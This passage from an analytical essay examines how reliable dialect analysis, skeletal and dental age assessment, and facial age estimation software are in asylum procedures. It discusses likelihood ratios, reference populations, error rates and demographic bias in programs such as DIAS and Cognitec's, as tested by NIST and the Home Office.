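| Speakers of the other three Nigerian languages | 45.1% | 52.0% |
| The speakers from Ghana and Guinea | 20.6% | 28.0% |

Linguistic training made no significant difference, but sharing the speaker's first language helped a great deal. This supports using native speakers, but only for varieties close to their own. Matras found that Verified often used the same Syrian analyst for both Arabic and Kurmanji, and for applicants from places as far apart as Aleppo and Daraa. The 45% figure may be a better guide to that work than the 77% figure. Matras also objects that others cannot check an analyst's impression. For example, one of Verified's consultants declared an applicant "pure" Egyptian from his melody and accent without naming a particular feature.

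In *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers*, Muhammad Gombe (2021) added 13 phoneticians based in Britain and an automatic accent recogniser to the comparison. Both did best on the English of Yoruba speakers, who are known for dropping and adding *h*. Software and outside experts may therefore do better on accents with conspicuous markers.

Some evidence from real cases comes from the Netherlands, where a 2007 amnesty allowed some asylum seekers whose claims had failed to reveal their true identities. The immigration service could then check 124 of its old language analyses, and Tina Cambier-Langeveld published a closer study of eight in which an outside expert had also written a report. The service's native speakers, supervised by linguists, had correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight. Only one outside expert had done so, and that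 expert was the only native speaker of the language among them. Two others had said they could not determine the origin.

Maaike Verrips, who directed a Dutch company that supplies such outside experts, objected that all eight applicants had made false claims and that the service had caught all of them. The eight cases therefore provide no evidence about specificity, here the share of truthful applicants whose claims an analyst accepts. An analyst who rejected every claim would also have scored eight out of eight. Successful appeals have the opposite problem. Applicants won eight of the nine appeals in Matras's collection whose outcomes he knew, but all 50 reports had gone against the applicant. The judges had also read the counter-expert's report before deciding, so their decisions are not an independent check on it.

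### What a recognition rate of 85% covers

In a reply to a freedom of information request, BAMF (2022) gave a recognition rate of about 85% for the Arabic models in DIAS. It has since described the rate as "up to 85%". It has not published the details needed to interpret that number, such as how many speakers it tested, how it knew their dialects, whether they spoke over a telephone, and how errors were distributed across dialects.

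The software was in use long before anyone outside BAMF could examine an evaluation. According to a paper from the German Bundestag, BAMF had produced 1,200 usable analyses by October 2017. It expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018, but in 2022 it said an evaluation was "still planned". A technical university in Nuremberg carried out an external evaluation in 2024. As of June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, BAMF had published neither the results nor a date for their release.

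The rate itself is believable for recordings like those used to build the models. At NADI 2025, a public competition in processing Arabic speech, the best program correctly identified which of eight dialects a person was speaking 79.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The two results are not directly comparable because the dialects and recordings differ, but both tasks involve choosing from a fixed list.

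Asylum applicants do not come from a fixed list. They may speak a dialect that the software doesn't cover, or a mixture of several. Programs of this type commonly score how well a sample fits each dialect and then divide each score by the total, so that the results add up to 100%:

percentage for dialect *i* = 100 × (fit to dialect *i*) / (sum of the fits to all dialects)

Dividing each fit by the total hides whether the sample fits any of the listed dialects well. Fits of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 85%, 10% and 5%, but so do fits of 0.00085, 0.00010 and 0.00005. If DIAS works this way, a person whose dialect is not on the list could receive the same confident report as a typical speaker from the Gulf. A developer can set a minimum fit below which the program gives no answer, but then has to test that rule on people who speak unlisted dialects.

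Human listeners also have trouble recognising speakers from outside the groups they are choosing between. In the Nigerian experiment, listeners could answer "non-Nigerian", but they assigned the speakers from Ghana and Guinea to one of the four Nigerian groups in 163 of 210 judgements. Testing listeners only on their own accents, which they identified well, would not have revealed this failure.

Suppose 1,000 people take the DIAS test, 800 of them speak a covered dialect, and the program correctly identifies the dialects of 680 of those 800 (85%). If it must always name a covered dialect, it is wrong about the 200 who speak other dialects, so its overall accuracy is 68%. Testing only speakers of covered dialects would still give 85%.

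BAMF says it uses DIAS only for people who speak a covered dialect. But it uses the program because it is unsure where they come from, so it often cannot know in advance who speaks one. People from border regions, members of minorities and people who have made long migrations are the least likely to speak a covered dialect.

For some languages, the list itself is doubtful. Mark Liberman, an American computational linguist who directs the consortium that sold BAMF most of its training data, told AlgorithmWatch in *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* that clearly separating spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he emphasised that he was not an expert on Persian languages. BAMF had added all three in July 2022, and it stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023.

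### Two hypotheses or an open question

Human analysts can also restrict the possible answers too much. In the reports that Matras examined, Verified compared each applicant's speech with two hypotheses. One was that the applicant came from the place he had named in Syria. The other was that he came from Egypt if he spoke Arabic, or that he spoke a dialect from the group found in northern Iraq and neighbouring Turkey if he spoke Kurmanji. Matras argues that this leaves no room for mixed speech or a third country. He prefers an open-ended assessment, in which the linguist collects features, maps where each occurs, and asks whether the combination fits the applicant's life history.

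Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, replied that this tests only one explanation, the applicant's own. (LAAP is another name for LADO.) Speech can be consistent with a story and still be poor evidence for it, if a false claimant would be just as likely to speak that way. They recommend stating the strength of the evidence as a comparison, which forensic scientists call a likelihood ratio:

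likelihood ratio = probability of this speech if the claim is true / probability of this speech if the alternative is true

A ratio of 10 means the speech is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a ratio of 1 means the speech doesn't help decide between the two. The official multiplies the odds based on the other evidence by this ratio, so the linguist does not have to judge whether the applicant is honest.

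They also doubt that analysts can test an applicant's account of later influences on his speech, because applicants or their advisers may add them to the account after seeing an unfavourable report. In one Dutch case, a woman said she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. The government's analyst found non-native features in her Kurmanji, and a counter-expert explained them by suggesting that she might have spoken Assyrian as a child, which she had not said in her original statements.

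Matras's account of Verified's practice raises a different worry, that a comparison can mislead if the alternative is badly chosen. The word *miš*, meaning "not", is common in Egypt and among Palestinians, whereas Syrians and Iraqis usually say *mu*. Suppose *miš* occurs in 95% of recordings of people raised in Egypt, 90% of recordings of Palestinians and 5% of recordings of people raised in Syria. Hearing it then favours Egypt over Syria by 19 to 1 and a Palestinian background over Syria by 18 to 1, but hardly distinguishes Egypt from a Palestinian background. An analyst who considers only Syria and Egypt will report strong evidence for Egypt and may miss that the speaker is Palestinian.

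Hoskin and colleagues define the alternative as "the claim is not true", which covers many possible origins. To calculate how probable a speech feature is under that alternative, an analyst has to average across those origins, weighted by how common each is among false claimants. If half of those who falsely claimed to be Syrian came from Egypt and half from Iraq, and *miš* occurred in 5% of Iraqi recordings, the average would be 50% and the ratio against the claim would be 10, not 19. The analyst therefore needs to know where false claimants come from, which is uncertain.

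The two sides also disagree about whether Verified chose Egypt by default. Hoskin and colleagues think this unlikely, since the firm says it picks an alternative based on what the analyst hears. But Matras found that all 25 Arabic reports named Egypt, while only 11 of the recordings contained distinctively Egyptian forms, which is hard to reconcile with a choice made case by case. Hoskin and colleagues could not check his findings because he declined to release the reports, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations.

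In one Kurmanji report, 13 of the 23 listed features (57%) were consistent with the applicant's claim, and 10 of 17 (59%) were consistent with the alternative. Verified nevertheless judged his speech "most likely inconsistent" with the claim and "most likely consistent" with the alternative. Some features may deserve far more weight than others, but Verified did not disclose its weights. An analyst using likelihood ratios would have to disclose them.

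Hoskin and colleagues rightly say that evidence must be weighed against an alternative, but one fixed alternative is not enough, as Matras argues. An analyst could compare the applicant's whole claimed history, including his years in Egypt, with several realistic alternatives. The likelihood ratio would then often be close to 1, and an honest analyst would report that speech cannot settle the case. At present, experts often contradict each other instead. Verrips has estimated that counter-experts agree with the agencies in only 30% to 60% of the cases they review. Applicants chose to contest these cases, so agreement across all cases could be higher.

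### A trial with speakers of known origin

Specialists have already treated LADO as a test that needs validating, building a framework to validate Lingua's language analyses. To measure error rates, an agency would also need a trial on people whose origins are known from evidence other than their speech. BAMF, for example, could invite applicants with authenticated passports and school records to take part, whether or not the EU AI Act required it. Passports would establish nationality, while school records and relatives' documents would help establish where each person grew up.

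The agency would need to recruit difficult cases, including people from both sides of a border, speakers of minority dialects, people who had lived for years in a second country, and speakers of dialects that the software doesn't cover. Some volunteers should try to pass as coming from somewhere else, because actual false claimants do. A coordinator would give each recording a claimed origin, true for some and false for others. The analysts would not know what share of the claims were false or have any other evidence. Every recording should use the same telephone line and time limit as recordings in real cases.

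The invented results below are for four groups of 100 Arabic speakers. They show the dialect to which the software gave its highest percentage.

| Background | Levantine | Egyptian | Another dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in Syria, no long stay elsewhere | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Raised in Syria, then several years in Egypt | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Raised in Egypt | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| Raised in Jordan | 76 | 4 | 20 |

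For someone who claims to have lived only in Syria, a "Levantine" result favours Syria over Egypt by 80 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 20, but favours Syria over Jordan by only 80 to 76, or about 1.05. An "Egyptian" result favours Egypt over Syria by 90 to 2, a ratio of 45. For someone who says he left Syria and spent several years in Egypt, the same result favours an Egyptian upbringing by only 90 to 40, or 2.25. After an "Egyptian" result, an official who started with even odds would be about 98% sure of an Egyptian upbringing if the person claimed to have lived only in Syria, and 69% sure if he said he had also lived in Egypt.

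These ratios need margins of error. If two people in a sample of 100 get a certain result, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, so the ratio of 45 could be as low as 13 or as high as several hundred. The agency would have to test more people before relying on that ratio. It would also have to check whether ratios from people with passports apply to people without them, for example by testing the ratios against applicants whose documents turn up only after the test. Since the ratios concern upbringing, an official would still need other evidence about how many people raised in a place hold its nationality.

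Wilson designed a study of current LADO practice using recordings the Dutch immigration service had provided, and proposed it to five agencies. The study never took place because too few potential participants would cooperate.

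## Age from bones and teeth: the effect of the reference population

Age is easier to study than origin in one respect, because many people can prove how old they are. Researchers can scan people who have birth certificates, record how mature their bones and teeth are, and use the results to interpret scans of people without documents. But a scan shows *biological maturity*, how far a part of the body has developed, while legal decisions depend on *chronological age*, the time since birth. To estimate age from maturity, examiners use a *reference population*, the people of known age whom researchers have already scanned. The estimate depends on where those people came from and, less obviously, on how many of them there were at each age.

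### From a scan to a stage

A growing bone has a plate of cartilage near its end. When growth finishes, the plate turns to bone and the end fuses with the shaft. Examiners look for this change in the wrist, the knee and the inner end of the collarbone. Dentists grade the development of the third molar, or wisdom tooth, from A to H, where H means the root tips have closed. *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (2023), by the British government's Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC), recommends examining these four parts of the body and gives the following figures for males.

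| Part of the body | Image | Age by which half of males are mature |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and wrist | X-ray | about 18.7 |
| Knee (lower end of the thigh bone) | MRI | 18.7 |
| Lower third molar | X-ray | 18.7 to 20.8, depending on the population |
| Collarbone (inner end) | MRI | about 23.5 |

An intermediate stage of development covers a range of ages. Stage G, the last before a wisdom tooth is mature, occurred at ages 15 to 20 among males in a Chilean study and at 15 to 25 in a Malaysian study of both sexes. The final stage gives only a minimum age, because a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old can both have fully mature wrists.

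People of the same age differ widely in skeletal maturity. In a Swiss study, researchers X-rayed the hands and wrists of 119 boys on every birthday from 3 to 19. At 18, 28% of the boys had mature wrists, and at 19, 62% did. If an examiner read every image perfectly and classified boys with mature wrists as 19 and the rest as 18, the examiner would still be wrong about 28% of the 18-year-olds and 38% of the 19-year-olds. Sharper images would not reduce these errors, because boys mature at different ages.

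### Why the ages in the sample matter

Suppose 20% of 17-year-olds and 60% of 19-year-olds have a mature growth plate, and an examiner finds one in someone who must be 17 or 19. In a group with 100 people of each age, 20 of the 17-year-olds and 60 of the 19-year-olds have a mature plate, so the probability that this person is 19 is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the group has 300 people aged 17 and 100 aged 19, 60 people of each age have a mature plate, and the probability falls to 50%. A mature plate is three times as common at 19 as at 17 in both groups, but the second group has three times as many 17-year-olds as 19-year-olds, which cancels the difference.

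A researcher who simply averaged the ages of everyone with a mature plate would get 18.5 years in the first group and 18 in the second. Specialists call this *age mimicry*, since the estimate copies the mix of ages in the sample. To avoid it, they first use the reference population to estimate how probable each stage is at each age. They then add a separate assumption about the ages of the people being assessed:

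P(age | stage) = P(stage | age) × P(age) / sum over all ages of [P(stage | age) × P(age)]

The term P(age) is the share of people of each age among those who might be tested, before anyone looks at the scan. In *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals*, Heldring, Rezaie and colleagues (2024) treated every age within a fixed range as equally common, to keep subjective influence out of the result. But an even spread is also an assumption, and it is unlikely to be true of asylum seekers, whom officials usually refer for testing because they doubt their ages. If officials referred only people who looked about 25, someone with a mature wisdom tooth would be much more likely to be an adult than if they referred everyone who claimed to be 17. *Erroneous age assessment of young asylum seekers*, an article in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, makes the same objection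 to BioAlder, a Norwegian assessment tool that assumes an even age distribution, and warns that the tool's results mislead whenever the real distribution is different.

Examiners can reduce this dependence by relying only on stages that nobody under 18 seems to reach. *The distal femoral epiphysis in forensic age diagnostics*, a study of 392 knee scans, found the last stage of a six-stage scale only in males over 20.4 years old and females over 20.6. If no 17-year-old ever reaches a stage, anyone who has reached it is an adult, no matter how many 17-year-olds officials refer for examination.

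However, the youngest age at which anyone in a sample has reached the last stage depends partly on sample size. The study included 204 males aged 12 to 25, so if their ages were evenly spread, only about 15 were 17. None of them had reached the last stage, but the true share among 17-year-old boys could still be as high as 18%. It is probably much lower, since no 18- or 19-year-old had reached the stage either, but a larger sample or a different population could easily lower the minimum age. The method also fails to identify many 18- to 20-year-olds as adults.

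### The Greulich-Pyle atlas and automated readers

The most widely used reference for the hand and wrist is William Greulich and Idell Pyle's 1959 atlas. It shows a typical X-ray for each age, and an examiner looks for the closest match. The images came from well-off white children in Cleveland, Ohio, so critics doubt that the atlas suits a teenager from Eritrea or Afghanistan.

AESAC defends it on the grounds that researchers have tested it in many populations over six decades and found it reliable. The committee also argues that bone development does not differ consistently between ethnic groups, and that nutrition, disease and social status may matter more. If so, a reference sample from the applicant's own country would not solve the problem, because it might consist of healthy children from cities. Poor nutrition usually delays bone growth, though it seems to affect teeth less. It would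 therefore tend to make a young person's bones look younger, whereas hardship tends to make a face look older.

Findings on teeth still vary between studies. Across seven populations that AESAC compared, the share of 18-year-old males with a mature wisdom tooth ranged from 3% to 30%. Some of this variation may come from the researchers' methods. In *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures*, Mostad and Tamsen (2019) contrast a study in which all 1,200 people aged 20 to 25 had mature wisdom teeth with pooled data in which 9.4% of 25-year-olds did not. They suggest that the studies followed different procedures or trained their examiners differently. An agency that borrows a reference population therefore also needs its examiners to grade teeth as the original researchers did.

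How well the atlas works also depends on the legal threshold. Heldring and colleagues built a model from 15 studies that used the atlas in countries including Sudan, India, Turkey and Scotland. They tested it on 386 males and 301 females of known age from Australia, Lebanon and Pakistan. The model correctly placed 88% of the males and 91% of the females above or below 15. At the 18-year threshold, it correctly classified at least 90% of each sex, but it identified only a third of the adult men and none of the adult women as adults. The overall percentages were high because the test group contained few adults.

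Software can now read these X-rays. Doctors use a program called BoneXpert to assess children's growth, but AESAC advised against applying it to asylum seekers without further validation because its developers had not designed it for that purpose. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, published in March 2026, reports an average error of 8.18 months for people aged 15 to 19. It treats this as a margin of about 8 months either way, which is too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 42% of them are larger than the average error, and an interval covering 95% of people would extend about 20 months either way. The paper sensibly recommends reporting a probability that the person is over 18 instead of a verdict.

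An automated reader mainly strengthens the generalisation step in Kane's chain of inferences, because it gives the same result every time it reads the same image. It does not make the extrapolation from a mature wrist to an age any safer.

### Sweden's knee scans and wisdom teeth

About 35,000 unaccompanied children sought asylum in Sweden in the autumn of 2015, many without reliable identity documents. In May 2016 the government told the National Board of Forensic Medicine (Rättsmedicinalverket) to start medical age assessments quickly, and the board began them in March 2017. Its method combines an X-ray of the lower wisdom teeth with an MRI of the growth plate at the knee. Two dentists independently judge whether the teeth are mature, and two radiologists do the same for the knee. If either pair disagrees, the part they examined counts as immature.

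Under the 2017 rules, the forensic board assessed a male as 18 or over if *either* his teeth or his knee was mature. The choice of rule matters as much as the quality of the images. According to figures that AESAC cites, 25% of males have a mature knee at 18 and 11% have a mature wisdom tooth. If the two develop independently among people of the same age, a boy about to turn 18 would have a 3% risk of being taken for an adult under a rule that required both, and a 33% risk under the Swedish rule. Requiring both would also classify more adults as children. The forensic board began requiring both for females in 2018, after a study found that most girls of 16 and 17 already had mature knees.

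The forensic board had published no study of how the whole procedure performed on people of known age. Mostad, a statistician, and Tamsen, a forensic doctor, tried to estimate the procedure's error rates from the results for the 9,280 males the board tested in 2017. The table shows how many males fell into each group when both images were readable, and what percentage of each group Mostad and Tamsen estimated were children.

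| | Knee mature | Knee immature |
|---|---|---|
| Teeth mature | 4,176 (1% children) | 348 (24% children) |
| Teeth immature | 1,735 (19% children) | 1,087 (63% children) |

Researchers started with published studies of how knees and teeth mature with age, and with a loose assumption about the ages of the people tested. They then ran a simulation to search for combinations of ages and rates of development that could have produced the observed counts. This is one of several ways to estimate errors without trusted labels.

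Five times as many males had a mature knee and immature teeth as had mature teeth and an immature knee, so knees, as the forensic board's radiologists graded them, must mature earlier than teeth. The board had said that knees generally mature later. Mostad and Tamsen estimated that knees matured about 1 to 1.5 years earlier under all the starting assumptions they tried.

The error rates were much less certain. The simulation put the share of children among the tested males at about 15%, with a plausible range of 1% to 34%. It estimated that about 33% of those children were classified as adults (6% to 61%) and about 7% of the men were classified as children (2% to 14%). The counts alone cannot narrow these ranges, because they would be the same if everyone tested were a year younger and everyone's knees and teeth matured a year earlier. Only the published studies tie the results to actual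 ages, and those studies disagree. When Mostad and Tamsen changed their assumptions about when knees and teeth mature, their estimate of the share of children among males with a mature knee and immature teeth ranged from 7% to 41%.

In a second warning, German scientists who had developed a similar knee method reviewed 137 knees that the forensic board had judged mature and considered 75 of them (55%) immature. The cases were not a random sample, because private individuals had arranged the second opinions, but this is a high rate of disagreement about images that two radiologists had already agreed on. The forensic board responded by checking its readings, as in Rättsmedicinalverket's *Kvalitetsgranskning av knäbedömningar*. Mostad and Tamsen pointed out that the board had examined reliability but not validity.

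A government inquiry then reviewed the method in *Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (2021). It reported the forensic board's own estimates that the method would classify 10% of boys aged 15 to 18 as adults and 22% of men aged 18 to 21 as children. For boys aged 17, the estimated share classified as adults rose to 20%. This may partly explain why Mostad and Tamsen's estimate was higher, since boys whose ages officials doubt are probably closer to 18 than to 15.

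The forensic board also estimated that 11% of the males it classified as adults were really children. That figure depends on its assumption that ages were evenly spread between 15 and 21. At its error rates, 10 out of 100 boys and 78 out of 100 men would be classified as adults, so 10 of the 88 supposed adults, or 11%, would be children. If three boys were tested for every man, the figure would be 28%. If only 15% of those tested were boys, it would be about 2%.

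The inquiry concluded that the forensic board should have published a full account of its assumptions and uncertainties before it started testing, and should now show how its results change under different assumptions. It also noted that the board had changed its calculations, so the same combination of knee and tooth findings had led to different statements in different years. At the inquiry's request, SBU, the Swedish agency that evaluates medical methods, reviewed the research in *Åldersbedömning*. It judged the evidence for both the knee and the tooth method insufficient and found no study of the two combined.

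The inquiry was also supposed to commission new research. SBU questioned the value of this in *Remissvar för delbetänkande Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (2022), because natural variation will always prevent anyone from determining age with certainty from maturity. SBU was right about the variation, but a study could still have measured how often the combined method misclassifies people. The next government closed the inquiry early. In *Utredningen om medicinska åldersbedömningar*, Justice Minister Strömmer (2023) said the government trusted the forensic board and did not think it should direct agencies' research.

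Forensic board staff and other researchers have since tested the board's newer probability model on people of known age. Heldring and colleagues report that the tooth model correctly classified 95% of males under 18 and 90% of adult men, and the knee model 96% and 82%. The tooth model's test group included children as young as 7 or 8, who are easy to tell from adults, so the 95% figure is probably too high for 17-year-olds. The knee and tooth data also came from different people, so the test could not show whether people whose teeth mature early also have knees that mature early. *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* uses more suitable data, from 542 German volunteers aged 12 to 24 who had MRI scans of both their knees and their teeth. Its results may not apply to Sweden's wisdom-tooth X-rays or to young people from other countries.

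### Testing the claimed age

AESAC proposed that British examiners assess whether a person's claimed age is possible instead of estimating his age. Social workers would first make their own assessment of his age through interviews, without seeing any scans. The committee noted that nobody had tested the accuracy of these interviews either, and called for urgent research. Examiners would then calculate a likelihood ratio, here the probability of the scan results at the age the social workers assigned divided by the probability of those results at the claimed age.

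The committee's example is a young Iranian man who claims to be 17 years and 7 months old and whom social workers judge to be four years older. If his wrist, wisdom teeth and collarbone are all immature, the ratio is 1/375, which strongly supports his claim. If his wrist and teeth are mature but his collarbone is not, the ratio is 56, which the committee calls moderate support for the social workers.

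This approach has an advantage over Sweden's because the ratio does not depend on how many people of each age officials refer, although the decision still does. AESAC says the ratio expresses the "balance of probabilities" as a single number, but this is true only if the two ages were equally likely before the scan. A ratio of 56 makes the assigned age 98% likely if the odds were even beforehand, but 85% likely if the other evidence favoured the claimed age by ten to one.

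Comparing only two ages can also lead to the wrong legal conclusion. Suppose a boy of 17 claims to be 15 and social workers assign him an age of 19. His scans might fit 19 much better than 15, and an official might then treat him as an adult. The examiner should compare all ages under 18 with all ages 18 and over, but that again requires assuming how common each age is.

The ratio of 56 may also be too high. AESAC calculated it by multiplying the probabilities for the wrist, teeth and collarbone, which is correct only if the three develop independently among people of the same age. The committee considers this assumption reasonable because the collarbone matures after puberty. Heldring and colleagues reject it for any two bones and combine only one bone with the teeth. If boys whose wrists mature early also tend to have collarbones that mature early, the two findings partly repeat the same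 evidence.

The choice of reference population can change the ratio too. If 80% of 22-year-olds have mature wisdom teeth, a mature tooth favours 22 over 18 by about 27 to 1 when 3% of 18-year-olds in the reference population have one, but by less than 3 to 1 when 30% do. AESAC acknowledged that its curves came from a small number of studies and that allowing for this uncertainty would bring the ratios closer to 1. In *Dental Age Assessment* (2026), the forensic dentists' organisation IOFOS found no clear evidence that combining several dental methods improves accuracy, and it favours statistical methods that report a range of ages along with the most probable one.

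Medical bodies have objected on ethical as well as scientific grounds. The British Dental Association has opposed using dental X-rays to decide whether asylum seekers are adults, and in 2010 the Norwegian Medical Association recommended that doctors not take part in assessing asylum seekers' ages from wrist X-rays. AESAC puts the radiation dose from a panoramic dental X-ray at 0.018 millisieverts, less than a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight. But the person gets no medical benefit and may not consent freely. In Sweden, an applicant who refuses without an acceptable reason risks being treated as an adult. AESAC recommended that refusal should have no automatic consequences, since a young person may refuse for reasons unrelated to age. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would pursue facial age estimation instead, as a cheaper and quicker option (UK Parliament,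 *Age assessment checks*, 2025).

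## Age from faces: from benchmark photographs to the border

Facial age estimation needs only a photograph. Shops and websites already use it to keep children away from alcohol and pornography, but The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports no known case of its use on migrants before the British plan. Governments hold millions of photographs of people whose dates of birth are on record, so developers can test these programs on far more people than any study of teeth or dialects could recruit. But border officers would use the programs on people who, unlike those in the photographs, have no documents.

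### Average error and errors at a threshold

Developers train these programs on faces of known age and usually summarise their accuracy by the *mean absolute error*, the average gap in years between estimated and true age:

mean absolute error = sum of |estimated age − true age| / number of people

Mean absolute error ignores the direction of the errors, which matters a great deal at a legal threshold. A program that added two years to everyone's age would have the same mean absolute error as one that subtracted two, but only the first would classify 16- and 17-year-olds as adults.

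The Home Office says even the best programs have an error margin of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. If this is a mean absolute error and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 37% of people who have just turned 17 would get an estimate of 18 or over.

Testers therefore also count how often an estimate puts someone on the wrong side of the adult threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of children whose estimate reaches the threshold, and the *false negative rate* is the share of adults whose estimate falls below it. If being an adult is the attribute, these rates are 1 minus specificity and 1 minus sensitivity, respectively.

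### NIST's eleven million photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of these programs. NIST says developers anywhere can submit a program for free, as often as every four months. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated by NIST in August 2025) reports results for 33 programs on photographs from four American government sources.

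| Source | Photographs | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | Many taken live, some copied from paper prints |
| Arrests | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Standard police equipment |
| Immigration office interviews | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | Dedicated camera and lighting, plain background |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | Webcam, little time, faces often turned or underexposed |

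The conditions in which a photograph is taken greatly affect accuracy. For boys aged 14 to 17, the program from Cognitec Systems, a Dresden company that the British government later chose as its supplier, had a mean absolute error of 1.9 years on immigration office photographs and 3.4 years on border photographs. The share of these boys whom it estimated to be 25 or over rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, so the most serious mistakes became about ten times as common while the average error less than doubled. Poor pictures rarely prevent a program from returning an age, and Cognitec's failed to return one for only one or two border photographs in a thousand.

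Estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The six programs that NIST tested first overestimated his age in almost every picture, usually by about five years, and their estimates changed sharply from day to day. In a one-minute video of Patrick Grother, who co-wrote the report, the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. Averaging the estimates from several photographs would reduce this variation but not remove the overestimate.

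Eleven million photographs give precise overall averages but much less precise results for the groups that matter to a border agency. Hanaoka and colleagues compare people born in six regions, none of which includes Iran, Iraq or Syria. Their East African region covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, but not Eritrea, where BSB was born. The Home Office's guide gives a different list of regions, which includes Western Europe and Central America. At a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's program misclassified 8% of 17-year-old girls from East Africa, give or take 3 percentage points. For East African boys, the rate was 2% at age 16 and 0.6% at 17. Older boys should reach the cut-off more often than younger ones, so this reversal is probably due to chance in small samples.

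NIST does not certify the programs, set a minimum accuracy or ask what data a developer used for training. Its report mentions assessing refugees and asylum seekers as a possible use, but gives no separate results for them. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation for child asylum seekers* summarises a report in which the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a British coalition, argued that existing tests are unlikely to have covered young people comparable to those seeking asylum. Many of these young people have been through hunger, illness and long journeys, and most unaccompanied children who claim asylum in Britain are 16 or 17.

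### The leaked Home Office test

The Home Office plans to use a facial age estimation program at the border in 2027. Its contract for the program is worth £322,000 and runs for three years from 1 June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. Akhter Computers is the main contractor, and Cognitec supplies the program. Officers would use it only when they doubted a person's claimed age. Under the current rules, they can treat someone without documents as an adult straight away only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18.

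In April 2025, more than a year before the contract began, civil servants tested seven programs on 2.5 million images from Home Office records. The department refused to release their report under freedom of information law. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit group of investigative journalists, obtained a leaked copy and published the findings in June 2026 with WIRED and The Independent.

Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that the leaked report mainly covers the "best performing supplier", which it does not name. The Home Office has since confirmed that Cognitec was one of the seven. On average, the best program estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. The Independent reports that for people aged 17.5, one estimate in 20 fell outside the range from 14 to 22.5. If the estimates followed a bell curve, their average would be 18.25, and a cut-off of 18 would classify about 55% of these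 17-year-olds as adults.

Errors were larger for girls and women, and the average error for males from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years, and an overestimate of that size would put a 14-year-old above 18. Officers would also use the program most on people from Sub-Saharan Africa, who made up 36% (2,331) of those whose age officials questioned in 2025.

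Most of the 2.5 million images came from applications for visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when officers would use the program. Those photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor The Independent explains how the Home Office knew these people's true ages. If some had arrived without documents, their recorded ages may be only claims or earlier official judgements.

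The civil servants suspected that the stress of the journey had also made some faces look older, but they could not separate this effect from the poor quality of the pictures. To separate the two, officials could photograph new arrivals with both a border webcam and a better camera, and repeat both photographs a few months later. A difference between the two cameras' age estimates on the same day would come from the equipment. If estimates from the better camera fell after rest and regular meals, the journey had probably made people look older. The experiment would not require anyone's true age, because it would compare each person only with himself.

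The Home Office said that the test's conclusions did not relate to buying from any particular supplier. It told Lighthouse Reports that the program is an "assistive tool" that does not replace human judgement, and that people whose age is uncertain will be treated as children until a further assessment. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to independently review the reports of its tests and trials. The review could find mistakes in the analysis but could not supply photographs or reliable ages that the trials had failed to collect.

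Some scientists doubt that the department wanted close scrutiny. It disbanded AESAC, its committee on biological age assessment, days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who had served on the committee, told The Independent that the department had turned down his offer to review the leaked evaluation. He suspects it closed the committee because members would have been "quite damning". The Home Office said that facial age estimation required different expertise. In October 2026, the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the department was still refusing to publish its impact assessments. The Home Office does not appear to have published any results from the 2026 trials by early December.

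### Why 16-year-olds looked like adults in NIST's photographs

Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for the version of Cognitec's program submitted in April 2026. The journalists extracted the numbers from NIST's chart of the share of 16-year-olds the program estimated to be at or above each cut-off. At a cut-off of 18, the program classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs as adults, and more than a third in the better immigration office photographs. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked Home Office test, but it comes from the American border photographs.

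Across all of NIST's image sources, the program classified more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, but less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. It made this mistake more often with boys in border photographs and with girls in immigration office photographs, so an auditor who generalized from one set would have been wrong about the other.

Cognitec replied that it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It said that demographic bias affects every program in NIST's evaluation, often because of image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with other programs of similar accuracy. The company is trying to reduce this bias with more varied training and test data, among other measures. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between groups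 were falling among the newest programs. However, the results Lighthouse Reports analysed come from Cognitec's new version, so they already reflect any recent progress by the company.

The two-thirds figure may overstate the danger, because it is based on a cut-off of 18 and the Home Office has not said it will use one that low. Better cameras would also reduce errors, although the immigration office photographs suggest that many would remain.

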